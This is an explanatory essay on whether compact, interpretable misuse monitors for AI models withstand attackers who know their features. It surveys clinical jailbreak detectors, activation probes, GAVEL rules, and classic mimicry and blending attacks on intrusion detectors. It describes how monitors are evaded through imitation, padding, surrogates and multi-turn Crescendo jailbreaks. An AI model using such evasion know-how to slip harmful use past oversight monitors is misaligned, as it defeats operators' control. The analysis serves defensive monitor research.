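# Can small, interpretable misuse monitors withstand attackers who know their features?

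## What small interpretable monitors are, and what an attacker may know

A misuse monitor is a system that reads conversations with an AI model, or the model's internal state, and flags harmful use. When it raises a flag, the operator may block the reply, send the conversation to a human reviewer or run a slower check that uses more compute. Many monitors are themselves large neural networks that learn from examples which texts count as harmful. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) object in *SafetyAnalyst* that nobody can reliably explain how such networks reach their decisions. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that use a few features and a simple rule. A monitor is interpretable if a person can read and check its features and decision rule, whether that person is an auditor or an attacker trying to get a harmful request past it.

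A feature is a measured property of an input that a detector uses to make its decision. A spam filter might use how often a certain word occurs, and a conversation monitor might use how far a message strays from the topic. The detector combines its features into a score and compares it with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, write the score as g(x), where x is the list of feature values. Their detector labels an input legitimate when g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise.

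The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Papers also report two summary figures, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct.

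### Four scores and a simple classifier

The easiest design to follow comes from medical education. On the 2-Sigma platform, medical students practise on simulated patients played by a language model. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects students' jailbreak attempts using four features: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behavior and contextual distraction. The paper defines a jailbreak broadly, as any attempt to steer the model toward unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behavior, so a student who is only joking around can count. Many of its examples are much milder than the misuse that would worry a company monitoring for fraud or weapons.

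Six annotators rated each of 2,302 messages for professionalism (1 to 3), medical relevance (1 to 3), ethical behavior (1 to 5) and contextual distraction (1 to 4). Higher is always better, so a 4 for contextual distraction means "not distracting". Nguyen and colleagues averaged the ratings and trained four small language models from the BERT family, which dates from 2018, to predict one average each. A second-stage classifier takes the four predictions and returns a verdict. The team tried seven classifiers, of which logistic regression is the simplest to work through by hand.

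In one harmless message, a student says that they are in the second year of medical school and asks, "Could I have a case about urology?" The human ratings average 3, 3, 5 and 4, the top of every scale. In live use there are no human raters, so models estimate the scores, with a typical error of 0.44 points for professionalism and 0.67 for contextual distraction. Suppose the estimates are 2.8, 2.7, 4.6 and 3.6. Logistic regression multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). With weights of −1, −1, −0.8 and −1 and a constant of 9 (all invented for illustration), z is about −3.8 and p about 2%. If the threshold is 50%, the message passes. A message with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 2 would get a z of 0.8 and a p of 69%, and the monitor would flag it. Anyone can redo that sum and see that low medical relevance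 and high distraction contributed most to the flag.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 281 messages from 11 conversations that they had kept out of training. The rates they report for logistic regression work out to 52 of 61 jailbreaks caught (85%) and 22 of 220 harmless messages wrongly flagged (10%). When they gave logistic regression the human ratings instead of the models' estimates, it caught 53 and wrongly flagged 10, so errors in the estimates mainly cause false alarms. More accurate scoring models would probably not catch the eight jailbreaks that were missed even with human ratings. Some of the messages that the automated system missed were polite, relevant requests for direct answers. Such requests defeat the purpose of the exercise, but none of the four features measures whether a student is sticking to the exercise. The sample of 61 jailbreaks is small, and Nguyen and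 colleagues regard some of the labels as doubtful.

A 10% false positive rate would also be a bigger problem if harmful messages were rarer than in the test, where more than a fifth of messages were jailbreaks. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would produce 85 correct flags and 9,990 false ones per 100,000 messages.

Related systems keep the four features and change the parts around them. Zheng et al. (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, have a language model assign labels in words. In one example, the model labels a student's question about what a patient's dizziness feels like "appropriate", "relevant", "safe" and "not distracting". *A Fuzzy Supervisor Agent Design for Clinical Reasoning Assistance* (2025) applies written if-then rules to such labels. If a message is unprofessional or ethically dangerous, the student gets the highest level of assistance. These rules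 are about as readable as decision rules can be, but they decide how much help a student needs and do not detect misuse.

### Harm trees, question trees and internal features

*HarmAnalyst*, by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, scores a request by what could happen if the AI complied. The system lists who would be affected, what harmful or beneficial actions could follow, and what effects those actions would have, and it rates each effect's severity, likelihood and immediacy. Adjustable weights turn this "harm-benefit tree" into one harmfulness score, which reached an AUROC of at least 0.88 in a preliminary test.

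The same researchers give the scoring formula for SafetyAnalyst, a system of the same design. The score is a sum over all the effects in the tree. Each effect contributes the product of its weights for type of action, likelihood, extent and immediacy, with benefits counted as negative. Li and colleagues fitted the 28 weights on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. A reader can see from the weights that a beneficial effect counts for about 7.6% as much as a harmful one, and that unlikely effects count for almost nothing. Across public benchmarks, SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 of 0.81, while the other moderation systems in the comparison scored below 0.72.

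The Agentic Classification Tree replaces numerical scores with yes/no questions. A language model answers the first question about a text, and each answer determines the next question. The text is classified after at most two to four questions, depending on the tree. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) start training with a neutral question that does not name the task. A language model proposes a new wording based on the examples the question sorted wrongly, and the procedure keeps the wording that gives the purest two groups. The procedure measures purity with Gini impurity, which is 0 when a group contains a single class and 0.5 when it is an even mixture of two.

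On 249 test prompts from a jailbreak dataset, the accuracy of the deepest tree depended on which model answered its questions. It was 90.8% with the small open model Gemma 3 4B, 98.8% with GPT-4.1 Mini, and 93.4% on average over four models. RuleFit, an older method that builds if-then rules from word frequencies and needs no language model, reached 96.8% on the same data. Because vocabulary alone is evidently enough to classify most of these prompts correctly, high accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence that a monitor would withstand attackers who choose their words carefully.

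Two further designs use the internal state of the model that holds the conversation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that redescribe a model's internal state as a long list of possible features (about 32,000 or 64,000 in these tests), of which only 50 or 100 are active at any one point in a text. To detect toxic language, the team counted how often each feature fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, kept between one and ten features whose counts differed most between the two sets, and flagged any text in which any of those features fired. This rule has no weights to fit. On 1,000 held-out English texts it reached an F1 above 0.90, and features beyond the first few added little. Toxic language is a narrower target than misuse, since a polite request for something dangerous need not contain any.

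An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations by one learned list of weights, averages the results over the text and converts the average into a probability. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their recent adaptation to safety monitoring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. This category is wider than misuse because it includes, for example, honest requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used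 about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of comparable quality, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

### Small and interpretable are separate properties

The probe is tiny compared with a language-model monitor and takes far less compute to run, but it is among the hardest of these designs to interpret because its weights are a long list of unlabeled numbers. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe raised a false alarm over someone who had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. They traced the alarm to the word "emergency" by deleting the word and seeing the verdict change, which they could not have learned from reading the weights. A jailbreak detector from NVIDIA is also lightweight but hard to interpret. It is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and its input is a list of 768 numbers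 that a separate model computes from the text. A person cannot tell what any given number in that list stands for.

Readable rules often depend on large models. SafetyAnalyst applies its 28 weights to the output of two language models with 8 billion parameters each. A question tree fits on one page, but a language model has to answer every question on it. The clinical monitor is smaller, with about 400 million parameters across its four scoring models and five more numbers in its logistic regression. A reader can check exactly what that monitor does with a professionalism score of 2, but can't tell by reading why the scoring model gave a 2. An attacker can therefore target the rule, by writing messages that deserve good scores, or the scoring model, by writing messages that get good scores without deserving them.

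Qwen-Scope falls somewhere in between. Its operator can trace every flag to a particular feature and place in the text, but the method works even if no one knows what the feature represents.

### What the attacker may know

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a detector while keeping its harmful effect. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector, or the detector's responses, to choose the attack. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) credits the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner with suggesting that every new defense should be tested against adaptive attacks. Evasion robustness is the share of harmful test inputs for which a given attack fails to evade the detector.

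A detection rate from an ordinary test does not measure how well a monitor withstands an attacker who knows its features. As Biggio and colleagues point out, standard machine learning assumes that the data keep the same distribution over time, and an attacker changes that distribution on purpose. The 2-Sigma students wrote their messages before Nguyen and colleagues had built their detector, so the 85% result does not show how the detector would do against students who had seen its list of features.

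Attackers differ a great deal in what they have to work with. The table applies the usual possibilities to the clinical monitor.

| What the attacker has | What that is for the four-feature monitor | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The feature list | The names and scales of the four scores | Judging by eye how a message is likely to score |
| The training data | Some or all of the 2,021 rated training messages | Training a similar monitor |
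| The full model | The four scoring models, the classifier's weights and the threshold | Checking any message in private, without limit |
| A surrogate | The attacker's own copy or approximation of the monitor | The same private checks, with less reliable answers |
| Scores | The probability that the monitor gives each message | Seeing whether a change helped, even when the message still fails |
| Yes/no verdicts | Flagged or not flagged | Seeing only when a message crosses the threshold |
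| No feedback | Nothing | Guesswork from general knowledge |

Biggio and colleagues define two standard cases of what an attacker knows. In the perfect-knowledge case, the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. In the limited-knowledge case, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data, and so collects similar data and trains a surrogate. The surrogate should be closer to the original if the attacker can submit those data to the real detector and train on its verdicts.

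Attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a detector in practice. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a paper on Android malware, acknowledges this but tests the case anyway because it puts an upper bound on how much performance the detector can lose. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that evaluations often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the feature representation. Assuming that attackers know a monitor's features is therefore close to the default in security research and not especially pessimistic.

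Later work mostly uses shorthand labels for what an attacker knows and can access. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge and access, a black-box attacker can at most query the system, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the no-box attacker, who has no knowledge and no direct access. These labels leave out differences that matter for a monitor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that black-box attackers may face a limit on queries, and may see probabilities or only the predicted class. NVIDIA's detector returns both a yes/no answer and a probability, so an operator who passed the full output on to users would reveal the probability as well as the verdict. A monitor that blocks replies reveals its verdict each time it blocks one, but if it only logs flags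 for later review, an attacker may learn nothing for weeks.

Cryptographers have long considered how much of this a defender should assume an attacker knows. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle may keep the design secret, but plans as if it were public and relies for security on the key, which is easy to replace after a leak.

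*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning and holds that a defender cannot reasonably expect the defense algorithm to stay secret, even against a black-box attacker. Some secrets remain legitimate, such as random numbers the system draws afresh for each decision, provided the attacker knows their distribution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that in any convincing test, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the system. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) takes the same approach to testing a detector of manipulated inputs. The attacker knows the classifier, both feature extractors and the transformation that uses the key, but not one fixed string of secret bits, and so has to plan across its likely values.

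It is unclear what would serve as the key in a compact conversation monitor. Features such as professionalism and medical relevance are easy to guess and hard to replace once known. The weights and the threshold could stay private, but there are few of them, and Li and colleagues have published theirs. Does a monitor with a handful of readable features still catch harmful conversations when the people writing them know what it measures? How much more do those people gain from seeing its scores or verdicts, or from having a copy of the model?

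## The view that known features will be imitated

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can look for a harmful input that appears normal on every measurement. Security researchers call this a mimicry attack and have used it against intrusion detectors, network filters and, later, detectors of malicious PDF files. The classic statement of the problem is *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002), which studied software that watches a running program for signs that an intruder has taken it over. Wagner and Soto argued that such software may do well against the attacks in circulation when it is written, but that attackers adapt to whatever defenders deploy. If one detector became popular, they argued, people who write attack scripts would design them to evade it, and it would stop being effective.

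### A detector that learns runs of six

A program must ask the operating system to open a file or send data over a network. Each such request is a system call, and the sequence of calls a program makes is its trace. In the 1990s, a group led by Stephanie Forrest at the University of New Mexico observed that server programs have repetitive traces because they carry out the same few tasks, whereas many attacks force a program into code it rarely runs. The group modeled its detector on the immune system, which learns what belongs to the body and reacts to the rest. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) gave evidence that short runs of calls are enough to tell normal from abnormal operation in several common Unix programs.

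To train the detector, its operator records traces while nobody is attacking. The detector slides a window six calls wide along these traces and stores every distinct run of six in a database. It then slides the same window along each new trace and counts the runs missing from the database. It ignores the arguments of a call, such as which file to open, and uses no weights or probabilities. Anyone can print the database and check a verdict against it, so the detector is at least as interpretable as a conversation monitor with four scores.

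Wagner and Soto attacked a version called pH, for "process homeostasis", which runs inside the Linux operating system. It slows a suspicious program down by making each call wait 2^m time units, where m is the number of unfamiliar runs among the last 128 calls. A user will not notice the delay from one unfamiliar run, but 20 close together multiply the delay by about a million. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reports that real attacks tended to cause delays of hours or days.

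### Why assume that the attacker knows the design?

Wagner and Soto's reason is that a detector's source code is very hard to keep secret once many sites have installed it. Each machine learns its own database of normal runs, but they argue that an attacker could still work out part of it, because a program's behavior depends mainly on the version and configuration of the system. The attacker could collect the databases of several similar machines and keep only the runs that all of them share. That list would be incomplete, but a trace built only from listed runs will pass if the target's database contains everything on the list.

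They also assume that the attacker can take control of the program without being detected. Many flaws let an attacker do this without causing a system call, so a detector that monitors only system calls cannot detect that step.

### The test for mimicry

Let A be the set of traces that do not trigger the detector's alarm, and let M be the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when A and M overlap.

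As a toy example of how the test works, suppose a program makes only three kinds of call, a, b and c, and the detector stores runs of two calls instead of six. In normal use the program repeats the cycle a, b, c, so the database holds the pairs ab, bc and ca. The attacker needs to make call a and, at some later point, call c. Making call c immediately after a sets off an alarm because the pair ac is not in the database.

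If b has no effect on the attack, the attacker can put any number of b's before, between and after the two calls that matter. M is then the set b\*ab\*cb\*, where b\* stands for any number of b's, including none. The trace abc is the only one in that set made up entirely of familiar pairs, and it passes. If b would instead ruin the attack, perhaps by shutting the program down, M contains only the trace ac. The overlap is then empty, and the attacker gains nothing from knowing the whole database.

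A defender can therefore try to shrink either set. A grows with the variety of legitimate behavior that the detector has to tolerate. If the program sometimes goes straight from a to c in ordinary use, for example, ac enters the database and the attacker needs no filler.

Wagner and Soto's version has the same structure on a larger scale. Whether Forrest's detector accepts the next call depends only on the previous five, so a finite-state machine can represent A. M has the form N\*m₁N\*m₂N\* … mₙN\*, where m₁ to mₙ are the calls the attack needs and N is the set of calls that can serve as filler. A finite-state machine can represent M too, so standard methods can quickly determine whether A and M overlap. The computation took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments, and a defender can also run it before deploying the detector.

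The result is worrying because N, the set of system calls an attacker can make without any effect, is so large. Wagner and Soto found that it includes nearly every system call. The detectors of the time recorded only that a call had occurred, so an attacker could pad with almost any call.

For a conversation monitor, A is the set of conversations that score below the threshold, and M is the set of conversations that obtain the harmful help. Nobody can write down M for ordinary language, so no program will quickly determine whether the two sets overlap. But one example is enough to show that they do, and the polite, relevant requests for direct answers that the clinical monitor missed were in both sets.

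### What the experiment showed

Wagner and Soto tested pH, the only detector of this type whose source code they could find to download. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from an FTP server, a program that sends files over a network. They picked an existing attack script for that server more or less at random, and pH detected the script in its original form.

Wagner and Soto built A from pH's database, including only traces with no mismatches, and built M from the script's own calls, with filler allowed anywhere. The search found no trace that pH would accept, because three of the script's calls could not be reached in the database of normal behavior, whatever filler was added. They then dropped those calls and changed the attack's goal from giving the intruder an interactive session to making one fixed, harmful change to the system. With this larger M, the program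 found a trace that pH would accept. The exploration took a few hours once the software was ready.

Filler alone had failed, so the attacker had to be willing to settle for a different harm. A defender who tests against one fixed attack script will therefore underestimate M. Similarly, a person trying to misuse an AI model who cannot get one kind of help past the monitor may find another kind nearly as useful.

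Wagner and Soto also checked the new trace with stide, a separate program that compares complete runs of six and is stricter than pH, and found no mismatches. They did not turn the trace into a working exploit or attack a machine protected by pH. They tested one script against one server program on one configuration of one operating system, and they did not measure how well an attacker could predict another machine's database. They concluded that they had established a risk but not how large it is, which seems right, because they proved that A and M overlapped in one realistic case.

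### What the attacker has to control

Forrest and colleagues, who invented the detector, discuss the attack in their 2008 review. They point out that Wagner and Soto's example needed 128 filler calls to hide 8 real ones, and that not every flaw leaves room for that much code. They also doubt that attackers can predict the database. When they recorded the same printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at the University of New Mexico, only 29% of the distinct runs from the first site also appeared at the second. An attacker who prepared a trace for one site would often have the wrong A for another. This weakens Wagner and Soto's assumption but doesn't refute it, because the attacker needs only one trace made from runs that both sites share. Forrest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly investigated how well such diversity defeats mimicry in practice.

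The attacker must also get their own code running inside the program, since otherwise they cannot choose its calls. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) re-examined the attacks in Forrest's first paper and judged that only one could reasonably have used mimicry. Most of the others misused features that the program already had. For attacks of that kind, M is small because the program's own code determines the calls. However, this sample is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because the attacks date from before anyone had a reason to imitate normal traces.

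Forrest and colleagues also cite research on the opening phase of an attack, the steps that lead up to the takeover. These steps can look anomalous, and the attacker cannot pad them because the attacker is not yet in control. Wagner and Soto had assumed that this phase would go undetected. In terms of the test, every trace in M has to start with the opening phase, so if that phase always causes mismatches and A allows none, no trace in M lies in A. A detector that tolerates a few mismatches may still let the attack through. With pH, a cluster of mismatches at the start would also slow down everything that came soon after it, however well disguised.

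Even so, Forrest and colleagues concede that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any monitor based on system calls, "assuming it is the only defense".

Most of these obstacles seem weaker when the target is a conversation monitor. Users write all of their own messages, which is like having code inside the program from the beginning. Long messages are common, and an operator that runs one monitor for all its users presents the same A to all of them. The point about the opening phase may carry over better, because if disguising a request takes several odd messages of preparation, a monitor that reads the whole conversation could detect them.

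### Detectors that measure more

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record more about each call, including its arguments and whether it failed, and to keep the database of normal behavior as small and precise as possible. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues followed the first part of that advice in *Anomalous System Call Detection*. Their detector ignores the order of calls and examines the arguments of each call separately. It checks a text argument's length, mix of characters and structure, and whether a value belongs to a known list. A small probability model then combines the results.

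The length check is an example of a feature that attackers cannot satisfy by adding filler, because padding an argument that is already long makes it more suspicious. The detector learns the mean μ and variance σ² of argument lengths in normal use. It gives an argument of length l that is longer than the mean the value σ²/(l − μ)², an upper limit on how likely such a deviation is. With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 100 (invented figures), an argument of 70 characters gets 4% and one of 220 characters gets 0.25%.

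On a standard test set with 25 attacks, the detector caught all 25 and raised 39 false alarms, while Forrest's sequence method missed 3 and raised 208 false alarms. Nobody had designed those attacks to evade an argument check, so the comparison does not measure resistance to evasion. A test on the FTP server is more relevant. It used an exploit that Mutz and colleagues describe as the basis of Wagner and Soto's example, and the detector flagged 86 of the exploit's calls. Mutz and colleagues argue that filler would not have removed any of these alarms, because the detector judges each call on its own.

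Mutz and colleagues ran only the undisguised exploit, whereas Wagner and Soto had padded the attack and changed its goal. This difference probably matters little here, because most of the flagged calls came from the exploit repeatedly probing the server for settings that would work. Mutz and colleagues say the exploit needs at least one such call. Probing happens before the attacker gains control, so changing the goal would not remove it.

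Checking arguments leaves attackers less usable filler, because calls added only as filler often have strange arguments. This detector excludes from A some traces that Forrest's sequence method would accept, but it also accepts call orders that that method would reject. Running both detectors and raising an alarm when either rejects a trace works better, because A then contains only traces that both accept. Mutz and colleagues recommend this combination and do not claim that their detector is immune to an attacker who imitates normal arguments.

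A different approach is to record where in the program each call comes from. Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors that read this information from the program's memory. ("Gray-box" describes what the detector can see, not what the attacker knows.) Some of these detectors record only the location of the call, and others record the whole chain of functions that led to it. They also differ in how many earlier steps they take into account. Gao and colleagues state that, all else equal, using more location information or more earlier steps provably gives a detector that accepts only traces the original also accepted.

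They then searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted trace that contained a common attack. On one configuration of the Apache web server, the attack needs six calls, but the attacker had to make 28 to get past a detector that recorded the full chain of functions and had one step of memory. With two steps of memory, no accepted trace contained the attack, even though the attacker knew everything about the detector. This is a real example of the toy case without filler. Recording the chains slowed a large test job by less than 6%.

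The result depends on the detector seeing true locations, and Gao and colleagues later showed that an attacker can forge them. Their forgery worked in a small demonstration program against their own versions of two published detectors and against the inventors' implementation of one of them. Forging adds traces to M that the designers had thought impossible, but it does not enlarge A. The attack must also carry all the false locations with it. For one server program these took up a few kilobytes in some settings, which may be more than a flaw leaves room for. Where the search found no accepted trace, forging does not create one, because the search had already assumed that the attacker could forge locations. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (2008) presented an alternative to searching for long, innocuous-looking sequences.

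### The price of a smaller A

Defenders cannot keep shrinking A without drawbacks. Inoue and Somayaji argue that the preoccupation with mimicry had made detectors worse at their main job. A detector that learns finer details of normal behavior needs more training and raises more false alarms when legitimate behavior changes. Some designers avoided false alarms by deriving A from the program's code instead of from observation, so that the detector accepts everything the code legitimately allows. But A then includes dangerous program features that nobody normally uses, and the detector misses attacks that exploit them. For the same monitored features, an A derived from the code is at least as large as one learned from use.

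The same researchers measured part of this trade-off a year later. For each call, pH stores which calls have appeared one place earlier, two places earlier, and so on, keeping each distance separate, rather than storing whole runs. A new run passes if all of its pairs are familiar, even if the full run has never occurred. *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) compared this method with storing full runs, using several weeks of recordings from a name server, the program that translates internet names into addresses.

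| Window length | Runs accepted, pairs | Runs accepted, full runs | False alarms per day, pairs | False alarms per day, full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 28,000 | 516 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | about 9.4 million | 958 | 0.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | about 2.7 trillion | 2,440 | 0.9 | 34.2 |

With a window of six, storing pairs cuts false alarms by a factor of about 35 and multiplies the number of accepted runs by almost 10,000. The factors differ so much because false alarms depend only on runs that legitimate use produces, and most of the millions of extra runs never occur in legitimate use. They therefore barely affect an ordinary test, but an attacker who knows the design can search for them. Inoue and Somayaji note that storing pairs may leave a detector more open to mimicry, and they suggest longer windows as a remedy. They still judge pairs the better method overall, because false alarms make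 operators give up on a detector.

The argument detector missed fewer attacks than the sequence method and also raised fewer false alarms, so the trade-off does not always hold. Adding detail to one kind of measurement tends to increase false alarms, but a better choice of what to measure can reduce both kinds of error.

### Blending in on a network

System-call detectors compare runs with a list, whereas most small conversation monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. PAYL, a detector that inspects packets of network data, is a closer parallel to these monitors. It learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length and flags packets whose frequencies deviate too far. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues asked whether an attack could match those frequencies. Polymorphic attacks change their appearance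 every time, so a filter cannot recognize them by a fixed pattern. A blending attack also re-encodes and pads its contents so that each new version looks statistically normal.

The attacker knows PAYL's algorithm but not its exact threshold, and can observe some normal traffic to the target. The attacker trains a surrogate on that traffic. The surrogate needed 8 to 14 packets to stabilize, depending on packet length. For a stronger version of PAYL, which counts pairs of neighboring bytes, it needed 18 to 40.

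Fogla and colleagues first set thresholds at which PAYL caught every attack from an existing tool that pads its packets but does not re-encode them to match normal traffic. The blended attacks evaded both versions of PAYL at those thresholds. Stricter thresholds did not stop the attacks, but forced the attacker to use more packets. With 730-byte packets, the attacker needed two when PAYL's false positive rate was 0.01% and five when it was 10%. An operator could hardly tolerate a 10% rate, so making PAYL more sensitive was not a practical defense. The version that counts pairs of bytes did only marginally better, because it raised the scores of both blended and normal packets and therefore needed a higher threshold.

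Computing such an attack can be hard in theory. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the blend that best matches normal traffic is in general NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also showed how to translate the problem into forms that good general-purpose solvers can solve near-optimally. A near-optimal answer is enough for the attacker, who only needs a score below the threshold.

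Fogla and colleagues suggested combining several models that use independent features, or having the detector choose at random which bytes to compare, an idea related to the secret randomization in a later detector called Anagram. They said PAYL's basic weakness was that, to keep up with a fast network, it used simple statistics that left out the syntax and meaning of the traffic. A packet can do the same damage with many different mixes of bytes, so the attacker could choose a mix that looked normal. They thought some slower detectors, which analyze what a packet's content would do, could still catch the blended attacks.

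## The view that readable rules help the defender more

If attackers will learn how a detector works anyway, as Wagner and Soto assumed, making its rule readable helps them little and helps the defender more. Reviewers can see why an alarm fired and explain it to a user who appeals, and they can look for features that track the wrong thing before an attacker finds them. They can also correct a rule without training a new model, and share the correction with other operators.

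In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) present a misuse monitor built around these advantages. They object that activation-based monitors usually learn from broad categories of misuse, such as "cybercrime" or "misinformation". A monitor trained on hate speech may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, and a reviewer who sees only the label "hate speech" cannot tell what triggered the flag.

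### Elements and rules

GAVEL uses 23 "cognitive elements", which name things the model may be doing or discussing as it writes. Seven are directives to the user, such as Click/Enter and Send/Transfer. Three are tasks, including Create Content and Build Trust. Six are behaviors, such as Threaten and Masquerade as Human, and seven are topics, such as Taxation and Payment Tools. Each element is a feature marked present or absent.

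To train the detector to recognize an element, the team used 300 short texts that express it, all written by GPT-4.1. They asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They then trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries a summary forward, to predict the elements from these activations. The network reads five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and gives each element its own probability, so it can detect several at once. Running it adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to generate each token.

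An element counts as present once its probability passes a threshold anywhere in the monitored window, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The published rule for phishing, messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up private data, is

Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information).

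If a user asks how to recognize a phishing message, the answer will probably mention private data, so Personal Information is present. As long as the model only explains, Create Content is absent and the rule does not fire. If the user instead has the model write a message telling readers to follow a link, Create Content and Click/Enter are present and the rule fires. The operator sees which rule fired and which tokens triggered it, and can use both to answer an appeal. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection, so nobody yet knows how much this information improves reviewers' decisions.

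The paper also prints the phishing rule in a more conversational syntax, but this version uses "grant" where the formula has Provide/Give. Grant/Approve is a separate element that concerns permissions. Anyone can spot the mistake by comparing the rule with the list of elements, whereas a similar mistake in a neural network's weights would be invisible. Reading the rule also suggests that it may be too broad, since a newsletter that invites readers to click a link would seem to satisfy it.

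However, the way the detector identifies each element is not readable. A reviewer can see that it found Threaten in a certain phrase, but not why the recurrent network classified the phrase that way. Nor can a reviewer see why the clinical monitor gave a particular score.

### How well GAVEL detects misuse

The team tested GAVEL on nine categories of misuse: phishing, SQL injection (attacks on databases), reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism, and scams based on taxes, romance and online shopping. For each category, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues, and the team set aside 50 of them to choose thresholds. It also wrote 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group. GPT-5 checked the dialogues. Each has 7 to 18 exchanges.

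GAVEL averaged an AUROC of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy of 0.96 when monitoring Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless dialogues that are not flagged. These scores are high, but one family of models wrote both the element examples and the test dialogues, so real misuse may look less like the training data than the test dialogues do.

The most informative comparison is with a classifier that read the same kind of activations but learned the nine categories directly, without elements or rules.

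| False positive rate on | GAVEL | Category classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Related harmless dialogues, average | under 1% | 7% |
| Related harmless dialogues, phishing only | 0% | 35% |
| UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| DialogueSum | 0.8% | 0% |

The last two rows come from 1,000 ordinary conversations split between two public collections. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe GAVEL's false positives on natural conversations as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 8.8% on UltraChat. That rate is close to the clinical monitor's 10% and would cause a similarly large number of false alarms if misuse were rare. The elements clearly helped separate misuse from harmless talk on the same subject, but the less readable classifier did better on ordinary conversations.

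The rules suggest an explanation. The election propaganda rule fires whenever the model creates content and electoral politics comes up. When the window covers a whole conversation, the two can be unrelated, and in a long chat elements accumulate until some combination satisfies a rule. An operator could test this by checking which rules fired on UltraChat, then narrow the window or add a condition. With the category classifier, the operator could raise the threshold but would have no comparable list of rules to check.

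In one small example, GAVEL was the only monitor in the comparison that did not flag a harmless lesson on database queries. Rozenfeld and colleagues can explain that GAVEL let it pass because its rule looks for a model that is deliberately writing malformed queries, and the model in the lesson was not doing that. They can give only a likely cause for the other monitors' false alarms, a remark by the assistant about arbitrary results.

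### Finding a false cue before an attacker does

An audit can also show that a monitor's success has little to do with what its designers meant to measure. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from June 2026, Ozmen and Majumdar studied Crescendo, an attack that spreads a forbidden request over several turns. They ran 7,525 of these attacks on four language models, and 69.6% succeeded. They represented each message as a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions, so a conversation became a path. Simple classifiers then used features of the path, such as its length and directness, to predict whether the attack would succeed. This is a different task from telling attacks from harmless conversations.

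The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. Ozmen and Majumdar found that the number of turns was by far the most important feature. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average, so a classifier could do very well just by counting turns. Removing this feature left the AUROC unchanged because the classifiers used the length of the path instead, which grows with every turn.

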